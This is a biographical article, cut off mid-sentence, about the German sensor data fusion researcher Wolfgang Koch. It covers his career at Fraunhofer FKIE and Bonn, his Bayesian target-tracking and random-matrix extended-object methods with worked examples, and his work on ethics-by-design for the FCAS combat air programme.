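# Wolfgang Koch: sensor data fusion researcher, chief scientist of Fraunhofer FKIE and professor in Bonn

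## Education, career and scientific offices

Wolfgang Koch (born 1962) is a German physicist who works on sensor data fusion, which combines measurements from several sensors with knowledge about the setting to estimate what is there. He is chief scientist of the Fraunhofer Institute for Communication, Information Processing and Ergonomics (FKIE), a defence research institute in Wachtberg, near Bonn, and teaches computer science at the University of Bonn. His technical reputation rests largely on his work in target tracking, which involves estimating an object's position and motion over time from noisy, incomplete measurements. Since 2019 he has also argued publicly about how armed forces can use artificial intelligence responsibly.

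Air traffic control offers a simple example of fusion. A radar tracking an airliner 100 kilometres away times the echo of its pulse, which gives the distance to within perhaps 50 metres. It measures direction less accurately, and an error of a fifth of a degree at that range shifts the position by about 350 metres across the line of sight. A second radar, viewing the aircraft at a right angle to the first, is most accurate in the direction where the first is least accurate. Combining the two measurements gives the position to within about 50 metres in both directions, which neither radar could achieve alone.

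Fusion across time works in much the same way. A computer uses the aircraft's last known position and speed to predict where it should be at the next measurement, a few seconds later. It then corrects the prediction with the new measurement, giving more weight to whichever is more certain. If the radar misses the aircraft once, the computer relies on the prediction. If a flock of birds produces an echo far from the predicted position, the computer can discount it.

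The underlying rule comes from Bayesian statistics. The University of Bonn's *What is Sensor Data and Information Fusion?* explains that the probability of a hypothesis, given the sensor data, is proportional to the prior belief in it times a likelihood function, which expresses how well the data fit the hypothesis. Engineers include the sensor's known faults, such as how often it misses a target, in the likelihood function. Carl Friedrich Gauss used a forerunner of today's tracking algorithms to calculate the orbit of Ceres, a planetoid that astronomers had lost soon after its discovery in January 1801. Heinrich Olbers found it again a year later.

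Koch and the radar researcher Peter Knott called fusion systems "power steering for the brain" in Fraunhofer FKIE's *Unveiling of the IEEE AESS Milestone Huelsmeyer Plaque* (2019), a brochure for a ceremony in Cologne honouring the inventor of radar. They wrote that people need such help once data are so abundant that nobody can evaluate them in any other way.

### From Aachen to Wachtberg

Koch came to sensor data fusion from theoretical physics. Born in Nuremberg, he studied physics and mathematics at RWTH Aachen and took his doctorate there in 1990 with a thesis on non-linear dynamics and ergodic theory. *Wolfgang Koch*, a biography on the International Society of Information Fusion website, names Gert Roepstorff as his supervisor. Non-linear dynamics studies systems whose response is not proportional to their input, so that tiny initial differences can grow into large ones. Ergodic theory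 studies when the average along one long path of a system equals the average over all its possible states. Neither field has much to do with radar, but ergodic theory, like target tracking, describes a moving system through probability distributions over its states.

He then moved to FGAN, the German defence research society whose institutes joined Fraunhofer in 2009. The ISIF biography gives no year for the move, but he was working with the society's tracking researchers by July 1997, when he and the physicist Günter van Keuk published a paper on tracking two aircraft that fly too close together for radar to tell them apart. *Günter van Keuk (1939–2003) and the Evolution of Data Fusion Research* (2023), an engineer's blog post about one of Koch's articles, lists the paper.

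The institute was by then more than thirty years old. Fraunhofer FKIE's *60 years of military science research* dates the institute's origin to 1962, when the Federal Ministry of Defence decided to found an independent institute for the use of electronics and computers in weapon systems. The Research Institute for Radio and Mathematics (FFM) opened in 1963. FFM is one of the roots of FKIE, which was one of three FGAN institutes before it took the Fraunhofer name.

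The move to Fraunhofer followed a recommendation by the German Science Council, which advises the federal and state governments. FGAN then had about 500 employees, and its chairman, Ralf Dornhaus, welcomed the plan as a chance to put more of their skills to civil use, according to CORDIS's *German Science Council recommends integration of FGAN into the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft*. But in a June 2026 interview with Jürgen Dickmann for DVN, a publication on vehicle technology, Koch said that FKIE had again become "a strongly defence-oriented institute", at the latest since Russia's attack on Ukraine.

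### Van Keuk and the research tradition

Koch (2023) marked the twentieth anniversary of Günter van Keuk's death with a history of the research tradition he had himself joined, *Günter van Keuk (1939-2003) and the Evolution of Data Fusion Research*. In Koch's account, work on target tracking in Germany led to the founding of the institute, FFM.

Van Keuk joined FFM in 1968. The institute had begun working on fusion in 1965, and its early work was on radar networks for German air traffic control. Van Keuk was among the first to track an aircraft with several radars using the Kalman filter, the standard method for repeatedly predicting and correcting an estimate. In 1969 he took charge of tracking with phased-array radar, and this work gave the Wachtberg school its particular character.

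A conventional radar turns its antenna and scans everything once per revolution, whether or not a new measurement is useful. A phased array consists of many small antenna elements, and the operator steers the beam electronically by shifting the timing of the signals between them. Because the beam can jump from one part of the sky to another almost at once, something must determine where to point it next. Van Keuk used feedback from the tracking computer to do this. The radar measures an aircraft again when the aircraft's predicted position becomes too uncertain, which happens sooner in a tight turn than in steady cruise. In a 1993 paper, he and the American tracking specialist Sam Blackman derived the minimum energy a radar must use to maintain its tracks.

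ELRA, an electronically steerable radar for air traffic control and air defence, was the test bed for these ideas. Wulf-Dieter Wirth, head of the electronics department at FFM, designed it. His obituary, Fraunhofer FKIE's *The Pioneer of European radar technology died at the age of 90* (2025), calls the system a milestone. According to the University of Bonn, ELRA was the first European experimental system to cover every aspect of a phased-array radar, from the antenna to track management. To cope with overload, the computer ranked its tasks by the threat each track represented, so that it did the urgent work first and performance declined gradually.

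In 1975 van Keuk founded a department for sensor data processing and control methods, the first unit in Germany devoted solely to fusion research. The American defence establishment coined the term "sensor data and information fusion" only in 1984. Koch was head of the department, now called Sensor Data and Information Fusion, by 2011. Van Keuk had retired in 2001, but it is not clear from the biographies whether Koch succeeded him directly.

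A history written by a co-author and later head of the same department, in the institute's anniversary year, is naturally friendly. The blog post about it provides some outside support. Its writer, who worked on multisensor fusion for the US military at Hughes Aircraft in the same period, regretted not having known van Keuk's work better. That fits Koch's account that the group's results gained wide recognition only after the Cold War, when van Keuk became more active at international conferences.

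The department has since expanded well beyond air defence. Fraunhofer FKIE's *Sensor Data & Information Fusion* lists four research groups, on distributed sensor systems, managing sensors and other resources, processing signals from antenna arrays, and integrated systems for uncrewed aircraft. The sensor management group continues van Keuk's theme most directly, because it tries to improve reconnaissance by controlling existing hardware better. Applications include drones that search for radioactive sources, a listening system for finding survivors after a disaster, and aerial reconnaissance to protect convoys in cities. Wirth, too, kept working with the department after his official retirement in 1999. His research there on battlefield acoustics led to a patent published in August 2024.

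### Chief scientist

It is uncertain when Koch became chief scientist, but he had the title by February 2023. The author note from that month to his *Perspectives on AI-driven systems for multiple sensor data fusion* (2023) describes the job as coordinating research and development on digitalisation in defence and security.

The post of chief scientist is separate from that of director. Peter Martini is the executive director of FKIE, and Christoph Igel joined him as director on 15 August 2026, according to Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft's *Christoph Igel Joins Fraunhofer FKIE's Institute Management* (2026). Koch told Dickmann that his role is to represent the institute scientifically and keep its strategy coherent, which includes closing down fields that do not fit its profile. He thinks a large institute needs less micromanagement than a small one, and that departments can have a good deal of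 autonomy if they trust one another and share information without being asked.

According to Koch, FKIE has grown from around 80 employees to more than 650 "over the last decades", though he did not name a starting year. Part of the growth came from reorganisation, since the figure includes the staff of Fraunhofer INT, a technology forecasting institute that FKIE absorbed, and of a new defence technology hub in Saxony. FKIE now has eleven departments, with work ranging from radar and communications to cyber security and the design of human-machine systems.

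Koch said in the same interview that the Ministry of Defence regularly asks how classified topics can still be used for doctoral research. He said the institute must clear what it publishes but cannot stop publishing, because much of the underlying science is of general interest and cooperation within NATO requires some openness. He also said that staff who leave go mainly to the institute's partners Rheinmetall, Hensoldt and Rohde & Schwarz, and only rarely to carmakers. Koch, whose institute advises the ministry and works with the companies that build the equipment, therefore makes his later arguments about military AI from inside the German defence establishment.

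In the same position, Koch works on the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a French, German and Spanish programme for a fighter, drones and the network linking them. According to an author note for *The Future of Information Fusion*, he coordinates the defence-related Fraunhofer institutes in the German technology development for FCAS and co-chairs a working group on the programme's responsible use of technology.

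Koch may well still run the fusion department, but this is less certain than his title of chief scientist because the sources for it carry no recent date. In an undated profile for Hessenmetall, an employers' association in the metal and electrical industries, he wrote that he did both jobs, and the University of Bonn lists him as leader of its working group with the same name as the department. In the June 2026 interview he spoke only of his role as chief scientist.

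### Teaching in Bonn

Koch pursued his university career alongside his work at the institute. He holds a habilitation in applied computer science from Bonn, a qualification above the doctorate that requires a further substantial body of research and confers the right to teach a subject independently. A scholar who has a habilitation and teaches without holding a chair may carry the title Privatdozent ("private lecturer"). Koch held this title in 2011, when the university reported his election as a fellow of the IEEE, the international association of electrical and electronics engineers.

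Koch has been an außerplanmäßiger Professor, a professor "outside the establishment plan", since January 2018. Universities award this title to experienced Privatdozenten for their research and teaching. It does not come with a salaried chair, and Koch's main employment remains at Fraunhofer.

Koch still teaches at the University of Bonn, whose *Introduction to Sensor Data Fusion* lists him as responsible for a master's course that began on 16 October 2026. Students of computer science and cyber security have two hours of lectures and two of exercises a week. The reading includes a short version of his textbook and a conference paper on measurements that reach the computer out of order, a common problem when distant sensors share a network. His subjects in Bonn also include signal processing, AI and resources management, which involves deciding how to use limited sensor time. Koch has also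 supervised many doctoral students from the car industry. He told Dickmann that civil manufacturers tend to optimise fairly simple algorithms for cheap hardware, whereas military robotics can combine better sensors with more complex methods.

Felix Govaers, a mathematician at FKIE, handles questions about examinations in the course. The university made him an honorary professor in November 2026, so the subject has a second teacher in Bonn from FKIE.

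### Offices in the profession

Koch became an IEEE Fellow in 2011 "for contributions to radar processing and target tracking theory". The board may elevate no more than 0.1 per cent of the voting membership to this grade in any one year, according to the University of Bonn's *Privatdozent Dr. Wolfgang Koch IEEE Fellow 2011*.

Most of his other work for the IEEE has been in its Aerospace and Electronic Systems Society, which publishes one of the main journals for radar and tracking. Around 2012 he was the journal's associate editor-in-chief and its technical editor for target tracking and multisensor systems, a job that involves managing the peer review of submissions. In 2015 the IEEE appointed him a Distinguished Lecturer, a specialist who gives talks to its members, and he became chairman of the society's German chapter. He has also sat on the society's Board of Governors, according to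 *Professor Wolfgang Koch*, a speaker biography from SSPD, a conference on defence signal processing.

Koch was president of the International Society of Information Fusion (ISIF) in 2013 and served on its board again, as an elected member, from 2023 to 2025. He was general chair of its main conference in Cologne in 2008 and general co-chair in Heidelberg in 2016. Since 2023 he has been an associate editor of the society's magazine, *Perspectives on Information Fusion*, for multitarget tracking and multisensor fusion, and ISIF lists that post as current.

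He also started an annual workshop, "Sensor Data Fusion: Trends, Solutions, Applications", under the auspices of both societies. Fraunhofer FKIE scheduled the eighteenth, now called a symposium, for 23 to 25 November 2026. IEEE AESS's *Felix Govaers* names Govaers as its organiser.

Koch has worked for many years in NATO's research organisation, where scientists from member states form task groups on particular problems. He chaired one on "Information Filtering and Multisource Information Fusion" and gave several of the organisation's lecture series. The University of Bonn's *Curriculum Vitae* describes him as the group's current chair, but it also lists as upcoming a NATO symposium on persistent surveillance that he was to co-chair in Quebec in April 2012. The text is therefore more than fourteen years old and is not evidence that he chairs the group today. The 2023 author note still described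 him as active in the successor body, the NATO Science and Technology Organization.

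## Research on tracking and sensor data fusion

The IEEE elected Koch a fellow for his tracking theory, which is based on Bayesian filtering. This method updates a probability distribution over an object's state each time a measurement arrives. The state is whatever the user wants to know about the object, usually its position and velocity. *Tracking and Sensor Data Fusion* (Koch, 2014), a monograph on the field's mathematics and its uses in surveillance, builds most of its methods from two steps, prediction and update.

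### Prediction and update

The prediction step carries the distribution forward to the time of the next measurement. If $x_k$ is the state at time $k$ and $Z_{1:k}$ stands for all the data up to that time, then

$$p(x_k \mid Z_{1:k-1}) = \int p(x_k \mid x_{k-1})\, p(x_{k-1} \mid Z_{1:k-1})\, dx_{k-1}.$$

The first factor under the integral is the motion model, which gives the probability that an object moves from one state to another. The integral adds up all the ways the object could have reached $x_k$. Because nobody knows exactly how a pilot will manoeuvre, prediction usually widens the distribution.

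The update step then applies Bayes' rule to the new data $Z_k$, with the prediction as the prior:

$$p(x_k \mid Z_{1:k}) \propto p(Z_k \mid x_k)\, p(x_k \mid Z_{1:k-1}).$$

Suppose the prediction puts an aircraft 1,000 metres along a line, with a standard deviation of 30 metres, and a radar then measures 1,050 metres, with a standard deviation of 40. If both errors are Gaussian, a one-dimensional Kalman filter gives the measurement a weight of 900/(900 + 1,600), or 0.36. The new estimate is 1,018 metres, with a standard deviation of 24 metres, which is smaller than that of either source. If possible manoeuvres add a variance of 324 before the next measurement, the standard deviation returns to 30 metres and the cycle repeats.

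Real radar data are messier because they don't show which echo comes from the aircraft. If three echoes lie near the predicted position, there are four possible explanations, because any one of them may be the aircraft or all three may be false. After five such scans there are 1,024 possible histories. A multiple hypothesis tracker keeps a weighted Gaussian for each plausible history, merges those that are nearly alike and drops those with negligible weight.

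In his monograph, Koch also describes "retrodiction", a backward calculation in which later data can resolve earlier uncertainties. He illustrates it with real radar recordings of two pairs of highly manoeuvrable, fighter-like aircraft in training. The radar scanned every ten seconds, detected the aircraft only 40 to 60 per cent of the time and produced many false echoes. Filtering alone gave tracks of little use for judging the air situation. Retrodiction with a one-minute delay made the trajectories easy to read, and delays beyond two minutes brought no further improvement. The recordings cover only two scenarios, but a secondary radar provided an independent check on the aircraft's positions.

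### Missing detections as evidence

A radar scan that produces no detection is also data. If the radar detects an object in state $x$ with probability $P_D(x)$, the likelihood of no detection is $1 - P_D(x)$. If $P_D$ is the same in every state, this factor cancels out and the prediction does not change. Otherwise, a missed detection shifts probability towards states where the radar is more likely to miss the object.

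Koch applied this to ground vehicles in a 2001 paper with the radar specialist Richard Klemm, and treated such "negative" evidence more generally in a 2007 paper. An airborne radar that searches for moving vehicles must separate their echoes from the much stronger echo of the ground. It uses the Doppler shift, the change in frequency caused by motion towards or away from the radar. A vehicle that stops or drives across the radar's line of sight has almost the same Doppler shift as the ground around it, so the radar loses it.

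Take a vehicle that is either visible, with a detection probability of 0.9, or hidden by its low speed towards or away from the radar, with a detection probability of 0. Before the scan, both conditions are equally probable. If the scan produces no detection, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{hidden} \mid \text{no detection}) = \frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.1} \approx 0.91.$$

The result depends on the initial probability that the vehicle is hidden and on how reliably the radar detects visible vehicles. If the vehicle initially has a 5 per cent chance of being hidden, one miss raises that to 34 per cent, a second to 84 per cent and a third to 98 per cent, provided it does not switch between hidden and visible from scan to scan. With a radar that detects visible vehicles only half the time, one miss raises a 50 per cent chance to just 67 per cent.

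The calculation matters most when the tracker decides whether to keep a track. If the detection probability is set to a constant 0.9, every miss divides the odds that the vehicle exists by ten, and the tracker soon deletes the track. A tracker that accounts for the blind zone keeps it, and the misses then indicate that the vehicle has probably stopped or turned. Koch notes in his monograph that if earlier evidence suggests the vehicle is a missile launcher, a stop may mean that its crew is preparing to fire.

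The method depends on an accurate model of what the radar can detect. A hill can hide a vehicle from the radar, as can low speed. If the vehicle is equally likely to be visible, slow or behind a hill, one missed detection reduces the probability that it is visible to about 5 per cent and raises the other two to about 48 per cent each. Further misses cannot distinguish between a slow vehicle and one behind a hill, but a terrain map can, which is one reason Koch includes maps among the information to fuse.

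Similar reasoning helps when two aircraft are too close together for the radar to separate, a problem Koch and van Keuk studied in 1997. Suppose the radar detects each aircraft with probability 0.9 when it can separate them, and their merged echo with the same probability when it can't. The probability of getting exactly one detection is then 0.18 in the first case and 0.9 in the second. If both cases were equally likely beforehand, a single detection raises the probability that the aircraft are too close to separate from 50 to 83 per cent.

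Other researchers have extended the idea. *Split Happens! Imprecise and Negative Information* (2022) uses the known boundaries of a sensor's field of view to work out where an object cannot be. In *Exploiting Clutter*, Zea, Faion and Hanebeck apply the idea to objects with a measurable shape. A detection from the background shows that the object does not cover that spot, so measurements that a tracker would normally discard can improve the estimate of the object's outline.

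### The random matrix method

Classical tracking assumes that each object produces at most one detection per scan, but a high-resolution radar may receive separate echoes from the bow, bridge and stern of a ship. A tight formation of aircraft produces a similar cluster, and the number of detections changes from scan to scan. In *Bayesian approach to extended object and cluster tracking using random matrices*, Koch (2008) proposed treating the ship or the whole formation as one extended object and estimating its shape along with its motion. He tested the method on simulated data from an aircraft formation that the radar could only partly resolve, and expected it to be useful for large swarms as well.

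The method approximates the shape by an ellipse. In two dimensions, a symmetric matrix $X$ with three independent numbers describes the ellipse's size, proportions and orientation. The square roots of the matrix's eigenvalues are the lengths of the semi-axes. The matrix must be positive definite, so both lengths are greater than zero.

Since the true shape is unknown, $X$ is a random variable, hence the name of the method. Koch gave it an inverse Wishart distribution, a standard distribution for unknown covariance matrices:

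$$p(X) \propto |X|^{-v/2} \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(V X^{-1})\right).$$

Here $V$ is a matrix that sets the expected shape, and the number $v$ measures how strongly the data so far support it. In two dimensions, the expected value of $X$ is $V/(v-6)$. The object's position and velocity have a Gaussian distribution.

Koch assumed that each detection scatters around the object's centre with covariance $X$, and that the uncertainty about the centre is a multiple $p$ of the same matrix. These choices keep the distribution in the same mathematical family after each update, so the computer only has to change a few parameters. The formulas appear in a survey by Granström, Baum and Reuter (2016), in *Extended Object Tracking*. For $n$ detections $z_i$ with mean $\bar z$, and a difference $\varepsilon$ between that mean and the predicted centre, the shape parameters become

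$$v_+ = v + n, \qquad V_+ = V + Z + N,$$

$$Z = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (z_i - \bar z)(z_i - \bar z)^{\mathsf T}, \qquad N = \frac{\varepsilon\varepsilon^{\mathsf T}}{S}, \qquad S = p + \frac{1}{n}.$$

$Z$ measures how widely the detections scatter around their mean, and $N$ measures how far that mean lies from the prediction. The estimated centre moves from the prediction towards the mean by the fraction $p/S$ of the difference between them.

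In this example, the predicted shape is a circle with a radius of 10 metres and $v = 10$, so $V$ has 400 in both diagonal entries and zeros elsewhere. The value of $p$ is 0.75. Four detections arrive, one each 20 metres east and west of their mean and one each 10 metres north and south of it. The mean lies 20 metres east of the predicted centre. With four detections, $S$ is exactly 1.

In the east-west direction, the prior contributes 400 to $V_+$, the scatter 800 and the prediction error 400, which makes 1,600. In the north-south direction the prior contributes 400, the scatter 200 and the prediction error nothing, which makes 600. The new $v$ is 14, so both sums must be divided by 8. The resulting values of 200 and 75 give semi-axes of 14.1 and 8.7 metres, and the centre moves 15 metres east. Changing the detections shows what each term does:

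| Four detections | East-west semi-axis | North-south semi-axis |
|---|---:|---:|
| Scattered, mean 20 m east of the prediction | 14.1 m | 8.7 m |
| Scattered, mean at the predicted centre | 12.2 m | 8.7 m |
| All at one point 20 m east of the prediction | 10.0 m | 7.1 m |
| All at the predicted centre | 7.1 m | 7.1 m |

The prediction error lengthens the ellipse because large errors are more plausible for large objects when position uncertainty scales with size. Even a single detection, which has no scatter, can therefore change the estimated shape. But if an aircraft turns unexpectedly, the filter may treat part of the resulting error as extra length.

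### Sensor noise and the repair

The main weakness of the 2008 method is that it neglects sensor noise. It attributes the whole spread of the detections to the object, although measurement error causes some of it. In his monograph, Koch defends this as a first approximation, arguing that the error of each measurement matters less the larger the object is. It fails for small objects, and also for distant ones because a radar's error across the line of sight grows with range.

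*Tracking of Extended Objects and Group Targets Using Random Matrices* (Feldmann, Fränken and Koch, 2011) addressed the weakness by modelling the detections with a covariance of $zX + R$, where $R$ is the known covariance of the sensor noise and $z$ is a scaling factor. This factor is usually one quarter, because points spread evenly over an ellipse have a quarter of the covariance that $X$ represents. The update then rescales the observed scatter before adding it to the shape estimate. For example, if the object and the noise contribute equally to the expected spread, the filter attributes half of the scatter to the object.

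Including noise makes the model more realistic but somewhat less mathematically rigorous. The exact update no longer stays in the same family of distributions, so the filter must approximate it. The filter uses the predicted shape in place of the unknown true shape and treats shape and motion as independent. Granström and colleagues say this independence assumption cannot be fully justified in theory, because both are estimated from the same detections. However, the approach allows the motion model to include turn rate and other non-linear quantities that the original method excludes. According to the survey, the modified filter performed better in simulations when noise was significant.

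In *Extended Object and Group Tracking*, Marcus Baum, Feldmann, Koch and colleagues compared the original and repaired filters with a rival method, the random hypersurface model, which Baum and Uwe Hanebeck had developed in Karlsruhe. That model places each reflecting point on a smaller copy of the object's outline and treats the size of the copy as random. It can process detections one at a time and extends to shapes other than ellipses.

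Their first simulation used a stationary ellipse 300 metres long and 200 metres wide. Each of 100 scans produced five detections on average, spread evenly over the ellipse, with a noise level of 20, 50 or 75 metres. The repaired filter and the hypersurface model estimated the ellipse accurately at every noise level, whereas the original filter made it too large. One can calculate that, with 75 metres of noise, a filter that uses the factor of one quarter but ignores the noise will tend towards an ellipse about 424 metres long and 361 metres wide, which is too round as well as too large. With 20 metres of noise, the figures are 310 and 215 metres.

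The second simulation used a stationary group of 16 objects, each of which produced one detection per scan. The methods gave different ellipses because the random matrix filters estimated the average position and spread of the members, while the hypersurface model was meant to find the smallest ellipse enclosing them all. A commander who wants to keep clear of a formation may prefer the enclosing ellipse, but the average spread is less sensitive to one straggler. Baum and colleagues concluded that the choice depends on the application. The inventors of both methods wrote the paper together, so neither side had an obvious advantage. However, the simulations included no moving objects, false detections or missed detections.

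### Turning objects and recent use

Between scans, Koch's 2008 filter keeps the expected ellipse the same and reduces $v$ by a fixed proportion, so that older data gradually lose weight. This works for an object that travels straight ahead, but not for a turning ship, whose outline rotates. The rule can also reduce $v$ below 6, where the expected shape no longer exists. The 2011 version prevents this second problem with a small change to the formula.

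In *A New Prediction for Extended Targets with Random Matrices* (2014), Granström and Orguner handled the rotation by making the change in the ellipse depend on the object's estimated motion. For example, a turn rate of three degrees per second rotates the predicted ellipse by three degrees each second. Their calculation also allows for uncertainty about the turn rate. Granström and his co-authors reported in the 2016 survey that this gave smaller errors than the earlier methods in simulations of an object turning at a constant but unknown rate. They added that good prediction matters less when an object produces many detections, because the update then corrects most of the error, but is still important when several objects are close together.

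The ellipse has proved adequate for many practical tasks. Granström and colleagues give the examples of tracking pedestrians with lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and tracking boats with marine radar. Boats are not elliptical, but the axes of the estimated ellipses matched the boats' real lengths and widths well.

Current research still uses Koch's representation. *Multipath Extended Target Tracking with Labeled Random Finite Sets* (2026) presents a method for tracking objects whose echoes reach the sensor by more than one path. It models an object's shape as a positive definite matrix with an inverse Wishart distribution and its motion with a Gaussian, and adds a gamma distribution for the expected number of detections. The random matrix is one component of a larger system that also estimates how many objects there are and which echoes belong to each.

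Other recent work replaces the inverse Wishart distribution, in which a single number $v$ governs the certainty of the whole ellipse. With that distribution, a filter cannot represent high certainty about a car's length and low certainty about its orientation at the same time. This suits road vehicles poorly, because they turn but do not change size. *Trajectory CPHD Filtering for Multiple Turning Vehicles* (2026) therefore estimates orientation separately from the lengths of the axes. *Decoupled Quadratic Kalman Filter for Elliptical Extended Object Tracking* (2025) also separates them and gives the lengths a log-normal distribution, which keeps them positive. Both papers cite a series of random matrix methods and keep the ellipse, but change how the filter represents uncertainty about it.

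### Mathematical models and learned models

Koch preferred explicit models long before he defended them against modern machine learning. In his 2014 monograph, he argued that sums of Gaussians could solve many practical fusion problems efficiently and made the underlying physics easier to understand. The main alternative was the particle filter, which represents a distribution by many random samples and needs much more computing time. He recommended it where no formula for the likelihood exists, for example when locating a transmitter in a city, because a computer must then trace how the signal bounces off buildings.

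In his June 2026 interview with Dickmann, Koch, who regards AI as applied mathematics, described FKIE's approach as a hybrid of mathematical and learned models. He favours learned models where physical models reach their limits, as in highly complex signal processing or in "electronic noses" that classify chemicals. When experts can already describe a process precisely in mathematical terms, he thinks it is usually better to use that knowledge than to relearn it from data.

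One of his reasons is that defence has little training data. A learned tracker needs many recordings in which the objects' true positions are known. According to the monograph, these are hard to get because experiments are expensive and the record of the true situation may still be inaccurate. In the recordings of the training flights, a secondary radar supplied the true positions, but this kind of radar relies on replies from a transponder aboard the aircraft, which an enemy aircraft would have no reason to send. Simulation can produce unlimited data, but a network trained on it learns the simulator's assumptions, including any errors, such as a wrong detection probability for slow vehicles.

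The scarcity of data also makes it harder to keep a learned model up to date. Koch told Dickmann that such models need continuous retraining because their performance declines as their data ages. An engineer who learns that an opponent's new drone turns more sharply can directly change the motion model in a mathematical tracker. But a learned tracker may need recordings of the drone, which may not exist until the drone has appeared in combat. Koch wants developers to be able to trace where training data came from, to make someone accountable for it and to protect it against contamination.

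His rule does not settle some cases, such as extended objects. A car's motion is easy to describe mathematically, but its radar echoes are not. Granström and colleagues note that the echoes often come from around the wheel housings, a pattern that an ellipse cannot describe. Carmakers can record such echoes in large numbers, so they could learn the measurement model from data and still use Bayesian filtering to track the car. An air force has far fewer recordings of an opponent's aircraft to learn from.

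## From sensor data fusion to military AI ethics

Koch developed his work on military ethics around the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a combat aircraft programme that depended heavily on his own field. In *FCAS* (2019), an article in German, he argued that the programme needed powerful algorithms for sensor data fusion and resource management. Resource management uses the fused picture to determine where to point sensors, where to send aircraft and which weapons to offer a commander. Van Keuk had combined the same two tasks decades earlier, when he used a tracking computer to steer a radar beam, but the equipment managed in FCAS would include weapons.

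Koch described several ways such a system could mislead its users. Sensor errors may differ from what the designers assumed. Algorithms may show objects that do not exist or miss ones that do, and an enemy may take over a sensor and feed false data into the network. Koch therefore wanted the situation picture to show what remained inaccurate, ambiguous or unknown. He also wanted the system to predict harm to civilians before an attack. Finally, he wanted engineers to build into the software the rules of engagement, the orders that state when and how a force may use weapons.

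He put these demands under the heading "Ethics as a technical design principle!". Reporting uncertainty is routine for a tracking specialist, because every track includes an estimate of its error, but writing software that incorporates the rules for using weapons was a much larger step.

### FCAS and the combat cloud

France and Germany launched FCAS in 2017, and Spain joined in 2019. They planned to bring the crewed fighter, its "remote carrier" drones and a secure network called the combat cloud into service from 2040. The drones would fly ahead of the fighter to find and attack targets or draw fire away from the pilot. Existing aircraft such as the Eurofighter would join the network.

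In *Elements of an Ethical AI Demonstrator for Responsibly Designing Defence Systems* (Koch, 2022), the cloud would pass on messages, check and fuse data, and help to manage sensors, communication links and weapons. For example, a drone might pick up signals from an enemy radar that show the radar's direction but not its distance. If a second drone some way off measures another direction, the radar must be near the point where the two lines cross. The cloud can then send a third drone with a camera to look.

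Under the original division of work, Dassault led on the fighter and Airbus on the overall architecture and the drones, so Germany was mainly responsible for the part that most needed data fusion. Koch told Dickmann that one of FKIE's early guiding questions was how to network different radars into a common air picture, which people would now perhaps call a combat cloud.

In *„Ethics-by-design“ für FCAS*, a set of slides from March 2023, Koch and Thomas Grohs, Airbus's chief engineer for FCAS, give the participants' own timeline of the work. German industry and researchers began a national technology plan for the programme in 2012, and from 2014 FKIE informally represented the defence ministry in debates about armed drones. In January 2019, according to the timeline, FKIE proposed making "ethically aligned engineering" part of the plan, and Airbus proposed founding a joint working group.

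### The expert panel

The working group became an expert panel on the responsible use of new technologies in FCAS. Fraunhofer FKIE announced that the panel would propose ethical and legal "guard rails" for the programme. Koch ran the panel with Florian Keisinger, Airbus's campaign manager for FCAS. In *Defence and responsibility* (Keisinger and Koch, 2020), they set the tasks of defining the relevant principles and then implementing them in technology.

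*Topics & Protocols*, the record on the FCAS Forum's website, lists 21 participants at the first meeting, in September 2019, and 29 at the March 2023 meeting, not counting guests from parliament. They came from the defence and foreign ministries, the air force, the foreign intelligence service, universities, think tanks and political foundations. Members included the novelist Nora Bossong and the theologians Ellen Ueberschär and Hartwig von Schubert. The Catholic military bishop, Franz-Josef Overbeck, spoke in October 2020 about handling conflict constructively.

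FKIE described the panel as independent, and its members served without pay. Keisinger and Koch wrote that members answered only to their own conscience and did not have to share the organisers' views. But both organisers were working on FCAS, so the panel was never separate from the programme it discussed. It is unclear who paid for the meetings and the website.

The organisers also wanted to extend the panel to the partner countries. A Spanish colonel attended in October 2021, but the published lists name no French official. The timeline and agendas show how the panel moved from general questions towards one piece of software:

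| Meeting | Main business |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | Decision to work openly and focus on engineering |
| April 2020 | Decision to focus on standards and certification |
| October 2020 | Threats up to 2040; methods for building values into design |
| April 2021 | Airbus engineers' white paper; decision to build a demonstrator |
| October 2021 | Scenario and simulator concept; UN talks on autonomous weapons |
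| October 2022 | Demonstrator version 1.0; translating humanitarian law into AI |
| March 2023 | Demonstrator version 2.0; the IEEE 7000 design standard |

IEEE 7000 describes a process for addressing ethical concerns while engineers design a system. Koch presented it to the panel in March 2023, and the minutes record reasons a standard meant for civilian products might not fully fit FCAS.

In *Ethics of defence*, 18 members of the panel (in German, the AG Technikverantwortung für ein FCAS) wrote that a European system without a high level of automation would be ineffective and therefore pointless. They asked how an automated decision could remain a human decision. Koch also wrote a newspaper article with Bossong and Ansgar Rieks, deputy chief of the air force, in favour of a European approach to AI in defence. The panel's stated purpose was to propose guard rails. FCAS Forum's *Articles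 & Interviews* lists the newspaper article, the white paper, interviews and other contributions, but no agreed set of guard rails.

### The demonstrator

The panel's most concrete product was a simulator that let users try out an AI system in a realistic military task. Airbus commissioned it from FKIE and the company Data Machine Intelligence (DMI) Solutions. According to Fraunhofer FKIE's *How to implement ethical and legal principles for AI in defence*, former fighter pilots also worked on it, and the partners hoped it would help prepare FCAS for certification and ethical approval. Koch told Dickmann that one major German drone programme had failed because of problems with regulatory approval and the certification of algorithms, and that developers must consider both from the outset.

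The demonstrator covers part of the targeting cycle, the steps from finding a possible target to attacking it and assessing the effects. It concentrates on detecting an object, recognising its type and identifying it as hostile. The user plays the operator of the sensors on a drone flying ahead of the crewed aircraft. In Koch's 2022 design, the user does the task with and without AI to compare the two.

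In Koch and Grohs's scenario, the mission is to destroy an enemy power relay station near Affoltern, Switzerland. The enemy has concentrated SA-22 batteries in the area. These are truck-mounted air defence systems, each with 12 missiles and two double-barrelled cannons. An SA-22 takes about five minutes to get ready to fire, but then needs only four to six seconds between acquiring a target and launching a missile. It can attack four targets at once.

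The trucks are difficult to recognise. Crews may cover the weapons with tarpaulins and use different camouflage patterns. Many civilian trucks and trucks belonging to the user's own forces look similar, and some versions of the SA-22 are mounted on German-built military trucks.

Suppose, for example, that five of 500 trucks in an area carry an SA-22, and that the software finds 95 per cent of them but also flags 1 per cent of the other trucks. On average it will flag about five trucks with an SA-22 and five without. An operator who confirmed every alert would be wrong about half the time, even though the software classifies 99 per cent of the trucks correctly.

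The display highlights each object that the AI considers relevant and gives its type and a level of certainty. The operator can then open a confirmation dialogue, which offers three kinds of help:

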